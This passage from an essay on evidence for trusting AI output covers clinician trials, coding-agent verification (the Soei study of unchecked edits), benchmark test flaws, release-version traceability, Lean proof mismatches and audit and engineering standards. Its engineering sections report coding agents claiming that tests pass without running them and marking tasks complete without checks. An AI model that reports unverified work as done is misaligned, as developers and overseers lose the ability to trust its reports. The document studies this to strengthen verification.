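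The models in that trial classified images rather than writing text. Trials with language models have mostly compared professionals who have a chatbot with professionals who do not, which is weak evidence about the effect of the explanations. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues found that 50 doctors did about equally well with and without GPT-4, although GPT-4 did much better by itself. The doctors could read the model's reasoning, so good reasoning was evidently not enough to make them adopt good answers.

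Doctors can also follow bad answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the recommendations. These doctors scored about 14 points lower than the others, even though all 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

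Evidence on legal work comes largely from students. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete legal tasks. The work students did with a general reasoning model contained some invented material, while the work they did with a legal tool that retrieved sources contained about as much invented material as work done without AI. The tools differed in many ways besides their sources, so the trial does not show that the sources caused the difference.

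Software developers can often test an answer by running it, but they may misjudge how much an assistant helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown may not apply to newer ones. The developers' mistaken belief is another reason not to judge an aid by its users' reports.

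### What short tasks leave out

Experiments usually include many wrong answers, because researchers need enough errors to study. Theta was wrong in half of its answers and ChatGPT-5 in four of ten. A professional whose system is wrong once in a hundred cases might check its answers less and less, as the recruiters with the more accurate assistant did, and miss the one error. A 20-minute experiment can hardly reproduce the effect of months of good advice.

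Professionals also have evidence that participants lack. A doctor can examine the patient again or order another test, and an engineer can redo the calculation. This could make experts better than online participants at catching errors. But many experts work under time pressure and find out late, or never, whether they were right, which makes them more like the participants who got no feedback. Personal responsibility could matter too, since a lawyer who signs a brief risks a fine, while a participant who accepts a wrong answer about Brazil loses nothing.

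Short tasks may also understate the value of faithful explanations. Fok and Weld accept that such explanations may help people understand a system better over time. A radiologist who sees week after week that a model responds to the type of scanner might learn when to ignore the model. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show this kind of learning.

The obvious remedy would be to vary the explanations in a system that professionals use every day and record their decisions over several months. Researchers can give doctors deliberately wrong advice about written test cases, as Jabbour and Qazi did, but they could hardly do so about patients awaiting treatment. Hospitals could instead study the errors the system makes anyway, but if those are rare, the study would need a very large number of cases.

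## Calculations, tests and logs as evidence in engineering

Many software developers now use coding agents, which are language models connected to tools for reading and editing files and running commands. Coding agents produce intermediate artifacts, which are separate products that people can inspect, such as test results and logs. The calculation sheet that revealed the wrong beam formula was also an intermediate artifact.

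An artifact adds details to a written account, such as a formula, an input or a result, that a person can compare with something outside the account. But an agent can write a file called "test results" as easily as a paragraph, so an artifact counts as evidence only if it meets some conditions.

### Four conditions for believing "all tests pass"

In an invented example, a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but its website charges for delivery on orders of exactly £50. A developer asks an agent to fix this. The agent changes "more than 50" to "at least 50" and reports that all tests pass. The developer wants to know whether the website now charges correctly, but the agent's report could fail to show this in four ways.

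A coding agent may report that all tests pass without having run them, because a model writes likely text and "all tests pass" is a likely ending for such a report. Evidence therefore has to come from something other than the agent's report, such as the output of the program that runs the tests. What the tests check also has to come from a source other than the agent. If the agent wrongly assumes that a £50 figure excludes tax, and writes both the code and a new test on that assumption, the test will pass because it contains the same mistake as the code.

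The tests may also have been unable to detect the bug. A test with an order of £60 passes on both the old and new code, whereas one with an order of exactly £50 fails on the old code and passes only if the fix works. A result is evidence for a claim only if it could have contradicted the claim. Šekrst and Geld set the same requirement for explanations of a model's activations.

Tests may pass only because of a settings file left over on the agent's machine, so somebody else has to be able to reproduce the result. Auditors use the term "reperformance" for carrying out a step again in this way.

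Finally, the agent may have broken the code by tidying it up after the tests passed, so the evidence has to refer to the exact version in use. Engineers usually ensure this by recording a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character does. A label such as "version 12" is weaker, because somebody can attach it to different contents.

The developer could receive anything from a bare statement to a full rerun:

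| What the developer gets | What it adds | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass" | Only the agent's word | The agent may not have run any tests |
| Test output copied into the agent's message | Details to compare with other records | The agent may have invented or shortened the output |
| A log that the test program saved where the agent cannot edit it | The tests ran and passed | No test may touch the bug |
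| A second log, in which the £50 test fails on the old code | The test can detect the bug | The agent may have changed the code since |
| A hash in the log that matches the code awaiting release | The result belongs to this version | The result may depend on the agent's machine |
| A rerun by somebody else on a clean copy | The result does not depend on that machine | The tests may check the wrong thing |

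A developer who reruns the tests on the old and new code hardly needs the agent's logs. The logs matter when a rerun is too slow or expensive, or when she wants to know what happened along the way. They record the agent's actions but not its reasons, so a log can show that the agent opened one file before editing another, but not that it used anything it read in the first file.

Zhong and Zhu (2026) propose a similar progression in *AI Harness Engineering*. A harness is the program around a model that carries out the model's commands and records the results. At the lowest of their four levels, the agent gets only the task and the project's files, and it leaves only a patch (a set of changes to the code). At the highest, it also gets procedures for reproducing the bug, diagnosing a failure before editing again and matching each requirement to a check. In a demonstration on one task, the higher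 levels produced more evidence, as expected, since the procedures require it. This does not show that the patches were better.

### How often an agent checks its work

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often a coding agent stops without checking its last change. They analysed 45 sessions in which the first author used the Copilot agent in the code editor VS Code for real work between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one request to the next. The agent edited code in 893 episodes. They counted an episode as verified if the agent ran any check after its last code edit.

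The agent's 3,697 checks, broadly defined, mostly consisted of running the changed program or looking at the result in a browser. Only 4.5% were formal tests.

A set of rules sorted the episodes automatically and labelled 224 of them, or 25.1%, as unverified. To find out how far the rules could be trusted, the first author examined 30 random episodes with each label. Of those labelled unverified, 25 really had no check. Of those labelled verified, 29 really had one. The corrected share of unverified episodes is therefore

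0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 ≈ 0.209 + 0.025 = 0.234

or 23.4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 17.1% to 35.7%, which is wide because the correction depends on two samples of 30.

An earlier version of the rules gave a figure of 42.1%, partly because it did not count some kinds of check, such as building the program or loading the changed code to see whether it worked. Without the audits, Khan and K S would have greatly overstated the problem.

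Khan and K S also looked at the agent's own to-do lists. Of 322 items that it marked complete after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the completion. The agent may have ticked off several items and then checked them together, so the share of work that went unchecked could be lower. They did not correct the 57.8% figure for classification errors either.

The prototype detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so a failed test counts as verification. The share of episodes without a successful check may therefore be higher than 23.4%. On the other hand, the prototype does not detect anything the developer tested by hand. The data come from one developer and one product. They are private because they contain passwords and other secrets, so nobody else can repeat the count. The result is good evidence that the gap exists but weak evidence of its size elsewhere.

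A log can also be wrong about what the agent did. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 never succeeded. A log that recorded each edit when the agent requested it would show all 40 as done.

### Letting a fixed program decide what counts

Coding agents usually decide for themselves when they have enough evidence to give an answer. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, give part of that decision to a fixed program. The model still investigates the code, but it has to submit its findings as typed records, which are entries of a set kind for particular slots in a form. One slot might hold an analysis of what a patch does to a certain test, and another the predicted result of that test. The program admits or refuses each record and grades the slot:

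| Grade | What the slot contains |
|---|---|
| Open | Nothing that counts |
| Filled | The model's prose |
| Cited | Prose with a file and line number that exist |
| Witnessed | A result that the program observed by running something itself |

The model cannot raise its own grade. If it claims to have reproduced a crash, the slot stays at "cited" or lower until the program has reproduced the crash too. The program also rejects any verdict that contradicts the record, such as accepting a patch that the model predicted would fail a test, and any verdict given while a required slot is open.

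"Cited" is a weak grade because the line exists but may not support what the model wrote about it, as with a working link in a chatbot's answer. A study by He and colleagues tested how far such records help when the agent cannot run any code and has to predict whether a patch will pass its tests. On 128 patches, half of them good, the system raised the accuracy of the model GLM-5 from 54.7% to 63.0%. On 200 harder patches, also half good, GLM-5's accuracy rose from 48.5% to 50.7%, which is about what guessing would achieve. The stronger Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 65.5% to 71.0% on the harder set. The comparison agents had only one run each, so small differences could be due to chance.

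The grade "witnessed" means much more. He and colleagues tested it mainly on null dereferences, a common bug in which a program tries to use a value that is empty. For example, a program might look up a customer who is not on file, get the value "null" and then ask for that customer's address. In Java, the language of the tested projects, this causes an error that can crash the program. Tools that analyse code without running it can flag places where this might happen. To confirm a warning, the agent has to write a small program, called a witness, that triggers the error. The harness runs the witness and accepts it only if the error arises at the flagged line.

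Using GLM-5, the system produced accepted witnesses for 293 of 475 candidates (61.7%). An agent with the same model, budget and acceptance test, but an ordinary command line instead of the typed records, produced them for 253 (53.3%). For another kind of bug, in which a program fails to close a file or similar resource, the results were nearly equal, with 62 of 117 for the system and 58 for the agent. The system cost $3.66 per candidate, compared with $8.83 for the agent.

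The typed records seem to have helped the agent find more witnesses, although each agent again had only one run. They did not make each witness more trustworthy, because witnesses from both agents had to pass the same acceptance test. In a separate check on 142 pairs of faulty and repaired programs, the test accepted a witness for every faulty program and for none of the repaired ones, although the agent submitted attempts for 138 of the repaired programs. Two fake error reports that the researchers wrote by hand would have passed the test for crashes, but no agent submitted a fake report.

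If the agent finds no witness, the candidate may be a false alarm or a bug that the agent could not trigger, so the other 182 candidates remain unresolved. A witness shows that the error can happen, but not that an ordinary user of the software could cause it.

### Evidence about the wrong version

Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, describes an AI system whose release depended on fourteen records of evidence. The field for identifying what had been tested was empty in all fourteen. The only other identifier named the slot in which the software ran, and it was the same for two different releases. The automatic checks did not detect the problem. The team fixed the cause, a wiring error, within a week. The paper is a single-author preprint, and the material behind this case is confidential, so readers cannot verify Azarang's account.

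Azarang uses the case to separate three properties. Provenance is where a thing came from. Traceability is how things relate to each other, for example which test belongs to which requirement. Justifiability is whether the evidence available at the time was enough to permit a release. A team can have excellent records of provenance and traceability and still release something it should not have, because only a check of justifiability can lead it to refuse a release.

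Checking that a test report describes the system being released is harder for AI systems than for ordinary software, because their behaviour depends on the model version, instructions, tools, searchable documents and settings as well as the code. Suppose a shop's chatbot passes 500 test questions on Monday. On Tuesday somebody rewrites its instructions, and on Wednesday the manager approves the release based on Monday's report. The program code may have the same hash all week, and anybody can trace the report to the chatbot, but the tests were run with the old instructions.

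For a justified release, Azarang requires that the team deploy the same software it tested, with the same configuration, and that the evidence come from that configuration and not an earlier one. Somebody entitled to approve the release must also have approved this version, and in the right order relative to the evidence. A scale of "assurance depth" then describes how much a release process demands:

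| Depth | What the process requires before a release |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | An authorised person approves, with no evidence required |
| 2 | An automatic check passes, but nothing ties its result to a particular version |
| 3 | An automatic check passes, and a hash ties its result to what it checked |
| 4 | The same as depth 3, and the approval refers to the same hash |

Azarang does not claim that depth 2 is safer than depth 1, since a person's approval and an automatic check guard against different things. The scale also does not measure the quality of the check, so a process could reach depth 4 with a single test that any chatbot would pass.

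Azarang graded 30 public software projects from their published records to compare what the projects promise with what they do. Azarang included fifteen of them because they used tools that produce signed statements about how a file was built, and all fifteen declared depth 3. Five reached it and two fell short. The public records were not enough to grade the other eight, mostly because seven of the fifteen had released only source code on the site, so there were no built files there to check. Those seven may have sound records for built files elsewhere, but Azarang did not look.

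Azarang also surveyed the documentation of 47 platforms, 20 for building and releasing software and 27 for running models and agents. None recorded a hash of the full configuration by default. Sixteen of the 27 saved numbered versions by default, but these may not record everything that matters. On Google's Vertex AI, for example, a saved version contains the addresses of stored files but not their contents. On Vercel, a team can redirect requests to a different model without creating a new version.

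Documentation does not always match what a platform does, and the grading relied on Anthropic's Claude models. Azarang had every entry graded twice, the second time without access to the first result, and the two passes agreed on 43 of the 47 entries about configuration hashes. But two sessions that rely on similar models can miss the same errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people working separately. A single platform that records such a hash by default would refute the claim.

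The finding also matters less to some teams. A team can calculate the hash itself, and Azarang acknowledges that a hash of the code is sufficient if the team fixes the model version, keeps the instructions and tools with the code, and prevents the system from searching anything while it runs.

### Tests that reject good code and pass bad code

An artifact can meet all four conditions and still mislead, because the test may not measure what the claim is about. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that AI companies have widely used to measure their models' programming ability, shows errors in both directions. Each problem comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source projects. The model is given the issue and the code but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after the fix, as with the £50 order, and others check that the fix has not broken anything else.

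OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's older o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution did not need. One problem was to make a program that draws diagrams of code include type information. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem's description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered things the description did not mention. For example, one set of tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs in a mathematical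 function, but the description mentioned only one of them.

OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, and flawed tests are one cause of such trouble, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The figure amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the problems OpenAI did not audit may include more flawed ones. That is still more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated earlier. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, so even careful review can miss many bad tests.

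OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning trace included a remark that the project may have added this parameter around a certain version. A pass that relies on having seen the problem or its solution is still evidence that the patch works, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could solve a new problem, which is what people wanted to learn from the benchmark.

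Code can also pass tests when the people who maintain a project would reject it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that maintainers would not have adopted roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, which were written by AI agents dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) METR adjusted this figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* gives a range of half to two thirds, depending on the model, and reports that the researchers included human-written patches already known to be good, to see how strict the maintainers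 were.

Maintainers have to work with the code for years, so they may reject a patch that fixes the bug but is hard to read or does not fit the rest of the project. The result therefore does not mean that half of the passing patches failed to fix the bug. METR does not treat it as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. Still, patches from these agents that passed all the tests were often not ready to use.

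Flawed tests can make a benchmark score too low a measure of what models can do, while the maintainers' verdicts suggest that the same score is too high a measure of how useful the models' patches are. More logs or reruns would fix neither problem, because the tests would give the same results every time. Somebody has to compare the tests with the purpose of the work. In the shop example, that means checking whether anyone has tested an order that falls to exactly £50 after a discount.

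### Records that nobody can read in full

The 45 sessions in the Soei study contained 102,233 raw records, an average of more than 2,200 per session. The longest session lasted about 43 days. On 195 occasions, the developer came back after more than half an hour of inactivity and had to work out what had been done. Reading all the records would often have taken longer than doing the work by hand.

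Complete records are also risky to share with an outside checker. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of the sessions. Their prototype avoids this by saving only a reduced log, without the contents of messages, commands or files. This log still has 42,398 entries, linked by hashes so that any later change to an entry is detectable. A reader can see that a check ran, but not what it printed.

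In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) propose "evidence-centric inspection", in which developers look at selected evidence instead of trying to inspect everything. Developers would see whether the code meets the requirements, the agent's reasons for its main decisions, and where the agent was uncertain or had made assumptions. Monitoring would continue after release because developers would treat even released code as provisional. Aleti and colleagues present this approach as a vision and do not test it.

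In their proposal, trustworthiness depends partly on what the system "chooses to reveal". But if the agent selects the evidence, that selection is part of its own account and not independent of it. For example, an agent that has not thought of discounted orders will not list them among its uncertainties.

A fixed program could instead select the episodes for a developer to review. Under the rules of the Soei study, she could review only the 224 episodes labelled unverified and skip the other 669. She would miss some episodes that had no check. One in 30 of the audited "verified" episodes had none, which suggests about 22 among the 669. She would also miss any episode in which a check ran and failed, because the prototype cannot yet record results.

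She could also check a random sample of the skipped episodes. If a tenth of them contained a serious fault, a sample of 30 would miss all the faulty ones only about 4% of the time. If one in a hundred did, it would miss them all about 74% of the time. Sampling is therefore likely to expose a careless agent but can easily miss a rare and expensive mistake. For changes that could cause one, such as changes to how the shop takes payments, she would do better to inspect all the evidence.

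Nobody has yet shown that selected evidence helps developers make better decisions. Khan and K S have outlined an experiment to test whether developers are less likely to accept false claims of completion when a display separates claims from proof. At least 16 developers would review replayed sessions containing such false claims.

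## Machine-checked proofs and the difference between certainty and understanding

A developer who tries a few hundred orders on the shop's website can still miss the one that goes wrong. A mathematical proof can cover every possible order, and a computer can check each step if the proof is written in a precise enough language. Programs for writing and checking such proofs are called proof assistants. One is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013 and which OpenAI uses for its mathematical results.

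### How Lean checks a proof

The user writes the theorem in Lean's language, as a formal statement, and then supplies a proof term, an expression built by fixed rules. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", one therefore needs a function that takes a pair and swaps its parts:

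`fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Here `h` is the given pair, `h.1` is its proof of A and `h.2` is its proof of B. A small program inside Lean, the kernel, checks that `h.2` proves B and `h.1` proves A. Together these prove "B and A", so the kernel accepts the term. If the user forgets to swap the parts, the term has a proof of A where a proof of B is required, and the kernel rejects it.

Few people write long proof terms by hand. They use commands that construct parts of the term, or they ask a language model. Neither has to be reliable, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

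Lean also lets users write `sorry` in place of a missing part of a proof and carry on. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten open problems in August 2026, none containing `sorry`. That rules out gaps marked this way, but a user could also assume a missing step as an extra axiom, so a careful reader also uses Lean to list the axioms each theorem depends on.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement, exactly as written, follows from the axioms, provided that the kernel works correctly. A bug in the kernel could let a bad proof through, but other programmers have written independent checkers for Lean, and anyone can run the proof through those too. The axioms could also contradict each other, in which case every statement would follow from them. Mathematicians have used similar axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction.

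A much likelier problem is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Suppose somebody tries to state that there are infinitely many even primes, which is false because 2 is the only one. The right way to say it is that for every number *n* there is a number *p* that is greater than *n* and is an even prime. The author instead writes:

`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Even p`

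In words, for every *n* there is a *p* such that, if *p* is greater than *n*, then *p* is an even prime. The proof is to choose *p* = 0. Zero is never greater than *n*, so the "if" never applies and the statement is true. Lean correctly accepts this proof. But the statement has an arrow where it should have an "and", so someone who saw only the label "infinitely many even primes" and the word "accepted" would believe something false.

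### Proofs that verify and proofs that explain

Even when a theorem is stated correctly, a correct proof may not help anyone see why it is true. There are two well-known ways to prove that 1 + 2 + … + *n* equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

One proof that the whole numbers from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 uses induction. The formula is right for *n* = 1, because 1 × 2 / 2 = 1. If it is right for some number *k*, then adding *k* + 1 gives *k*(*k* + 1)/2 + (*k* + 1) = (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)/2, which is the formula for *k* + 1. It is therefore right for every *n*. This proof requires knowing the formula in advance and does not show where it came from.

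The other is to write the sum forwards and, underneath it, backwards:

| 1 | 2 | … | *n* − 1 | *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | *n* − 1 | … | 2 | 1 |

Each of the *n* columns adds up to *n* + 1, so the two rows together make *n*(*n* + 1), and one row makes half of that. Somebody who had never seen the formula could discover it this way, though Lean would accept either proof.

In his 1978 paper *Mathematical Explanation*, Mark Steiner argued that an explanatory proof relies on a characterizing property, one that distinguishes something in the theorem from related things. The proof must make clear that the result depends on this property, and replacing the thing that has it with a related one should change the result in a way one can follow. The pairing proof meets this standard because it depends on the numbers going up in equal steps. For 3 + 7 + 11 + 15, every column comes to 18, so the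 sum is 4 × 18 / 2 = 36. For the squares 1 + 4 + 9 + 16, the columns come to 17, 13, 13 and 17, so the argument breaks down. Woodward's account of causes similarly requires an explanation to cover what happens when something changes.

Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that some proofs seem to explain without relying on any such property. Their examples include Leon Henkin's proof that every logically valid statement of a standard formal logic has a formal proof. They concluded that a proof explains only as an answer to a particular why-question, which is van Fraassen's view of explanation in general. On that view, even a proof by induction can explain something. A student who wonders why the formula keeps holding beyond the cases anyone has checked learns from the proof that each case implies the next.

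The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, but could not contain any of them. A computer spent over 1,000 hours checking the arrangements. Thomas Tymoczko complained in 1979 that no mathematician could read the proof through and grasp it as a whole. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced a version checked by the proof assistant Coq, which settled most remaining doubts about whether the theorem is true. Mathematicians accept the theorem even though their best explanation of why four colours are enough is still a long list of cases.

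### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts online, nearly all produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says machine-checkable Lean versions cover "many of the proofs", and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI also warned in the documentation that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

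Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one OpenAI manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), they belonged to a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations among the reasons.

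Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about those without Lean versions. thezvi is more confident, arguing that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found many more by now if the checking had been poor. This argument is stronger for the manuscripts that people can read.

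Praise for the results has come faster than confirmation. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers wrote that a human who had proved the result on the Riemann zeta function would get an instant Fields Medal, as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports. He was judging what the result would be worth, and he did so within hours or days of the release. The independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

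### A certificate for a different argument

A Lean proof usually comes with a paper in ordinary mathematical prose. The paper's argument can be wrong even when Lean accepts the proof, though readers may assume that Lean has checked both. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a bad proof. The theorem was that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, and the proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a correct proof with the correct factors, which Lean accepted.

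They then turned to the proof OpenAI had published in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI claims to have proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity (a point where the solution breaks down) in finite time. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it proves less than the paper claims. The Lean version also has a different bound on a pressure term, proved by a different method.

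Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. The extra derivative may be harmless, since the functions involved have derivatives of every order, but a reader who doubts the paper's version of the step can't use the Lean code to settle the doubt. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the proof that mathematicians are expected to read is not the one that a computer has checked.

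The mismatch arises because the model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in this process rewards staying close to the written argument. If that argument contains a mistake, the model has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve for all cases. Because this claim is about every possible text, it does not prevent people from comparing one lemma with its Lean version, which is how they found the discrepancies, with help from GPT-6 Astra.

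### What mathematicians say is missing

Some complaints are about the writing. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician, one of whose favourite problems was among those solved, found the paper so unintelligible that he would have thrown it out as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases.

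Better prose might not be enough. According to Mint, mathematicians also work on hard problems to find connections between fields and techniques they can use elsewhere, which a certificate doesn't provide. Somebody who knows only that Lean has accepted the formula can add up the numbers from 1 to *n*, but understanding the pairing proof would let them add up any evenly spaced list. More than two dozen Fields medallists warned in an open letter that the companies' rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics went further and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, in a statement that Terence Tao shared, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. The advisory group was milder and called publication a first step in human understanding of the results.

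OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the families. If the summaries are faithful, they may help a mathematician see how the model arrived at a proof, but a record of the search doesn't necessarily explain why the theorem is true.

Certainty is useful even without understanding. Mathematicians have spent months on the Navier–Stokes proof partly because the Lean version convinced them that it was worth the effort. An engineer who only needs a theorem as one step in a calculation may never want to know why it holds. Having neither certainty nor understanding is worse. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound, but it has kept the 1,147 pages private while five physicists decide what to do with them. The physicists first want to be convinced that the proof is correct.

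### Programs with proofs

Programmers can use Lean and similar tools to prove that a program does what it should for every input. A formal specification of what the program must do takes the place of the theorem, and like a theorem's formal statement, it can fail to capture what its author intended. For example, a shop might specify that the delivery charge is zero for every order of £50 or more. A program that never charges for delivery meets this specification, and Lean would accept the proof. Requiring the standard charge on smaller orders rules that program out, but the specification must also state whether the £50 is counted before or after a discount.

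Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) used *VERINA*, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, to measure how often language models write specifications that accept every right result and no wrong one. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the first version of the study, did this for 51.0% of the tasks. It wrote correct code for 61.4% and a valid proof for only 3.6%, with one attempt at each.

The model is old, and the figure for proofs in particular must be far out of date now that models produce Lean proofs of research mathematics. But progress on proofs does not automatically carry over to specifications. The kernel rejects a bad proof immediately, so the model can try again, but it does not reject a specification for leaving something out. Ye and colleagues could spot bad specifications by comparing them with the reference specification that came with each task. The shop has no such reference, so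 somebody who knows its delivery policy has to read the specification, even if nobody needs to read the code.

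## What auditors, engineers, clinicians and courts accept as evidence

The person who approves the shop's specification must decide how far to trust what the programmers tell her. Auditors, engineers, doctors and judges made similar decisions long before software could write explanations. Their professions have rules about when a person's account of a result is enough and what else they need when it isn't.

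### Asking the finance manager

Suppose a company's accounts show that a customer owed it £200,000 on 31 December. The auditor asks the finance manager about the debt, and the manager explains that the customer placed a large order before Christmas and always pays in January. Auditors call this inquiry. Under ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, inquiry can be important but ordinarily isn't enough by itself to show that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error big enough to matter to their readers. The rule is stricter for auditors of companies listed in the United States, who are regulated by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Under the board's *AS 1105*, questioning a company's staff is never enough by itself to verify a significant figure or to conclude that one of the company's controls works.

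Neither standard assumes that the manager is lying. She may honestly be repeating what she read in the ledger, in which case her account cannot reveal a mistake in it.

The auditor can inspect the delivery note. If the customer signed it on 4 January, the company probably recorded the sale in the wrong year. She can also ask for an external confirmation, a written reply that the customer sends directly to her. The customer might reply that it owes only £150,000 because some of the goods arrived broken. Recalculation would catch neither problem, since the invoices do add up to £200,000. She can also match December's invoices to delivery notes again herself, which is an example of reperformance, and may find that the staff missed the late delivery. Watching the staff do the matching is a weaker check, because people may work differently when watched.

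According to the PCAOB, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so ten more conversations with the manager would add little. The same is presumably true of ten more explanations from the same model. When an electronic record from outside, such as a bank statement, reaches the auditor through the company, the PCAOB also requires the auditor to test whether anybody changed it, or to test the controls that should prevent changes. A developer has the same reason to be wary of test output that an agent has copied into its own message.

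The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American industry group, warns that a sign-off by itself provides little or no evidence that a review was effective. The auditor has to look at what the reviewer did, such as which differences she investigated and what she concluded. Similarly, under the international rules on documentation, an auditor's spoken explanation does not by itself support the work she says she did. Badly designed computer analysis may not yield sufficient evidence either, as the PCAOB noted in the Federal Register (2024) when it tightened its rules.

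### Signing a design

An engineer's signature on a design identifies someone with good reason to check the calculations, though it doesn't show that they are right. In the United States, licensed engineers sign and seal designs, and state laws generally require the signer to have been in responsible charge of the work, which means directly controlling and personally supervising it. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers also forbids engineers to sign plans outside their competence. If a beam fails, the owner can sue the engineer who signed the design, and the state can take away her licence.

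Professional bodies have applied the same principle to AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in 2024 that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a professional engineer's judgment. That year, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a hypothetical engineer who used AI tools to draft a report and design documents. He checked the report thoroughly but only skimmed the designs, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board objected that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the designs, though it did not object to the drafting tool as such.

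An engineer who signed because the assistant's paragraph about the beam sounded right would be in the same position. She could use the assistant's calculation sheet, but only after checking the formula, the inputs and whether the real supports match the assumed ones.

### A short assurance case

A nuclear plant or an aircraft has too many parts for one engineer to check. For such systems, engineers often write an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about the system to the evidence for it. Britain has required one from offshore oil installations since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

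Suppose the engineer replaces the original beam section with one that has a section modulus of 330 cm³. The main claim in her case is that the new beam is adequate for an office floor.

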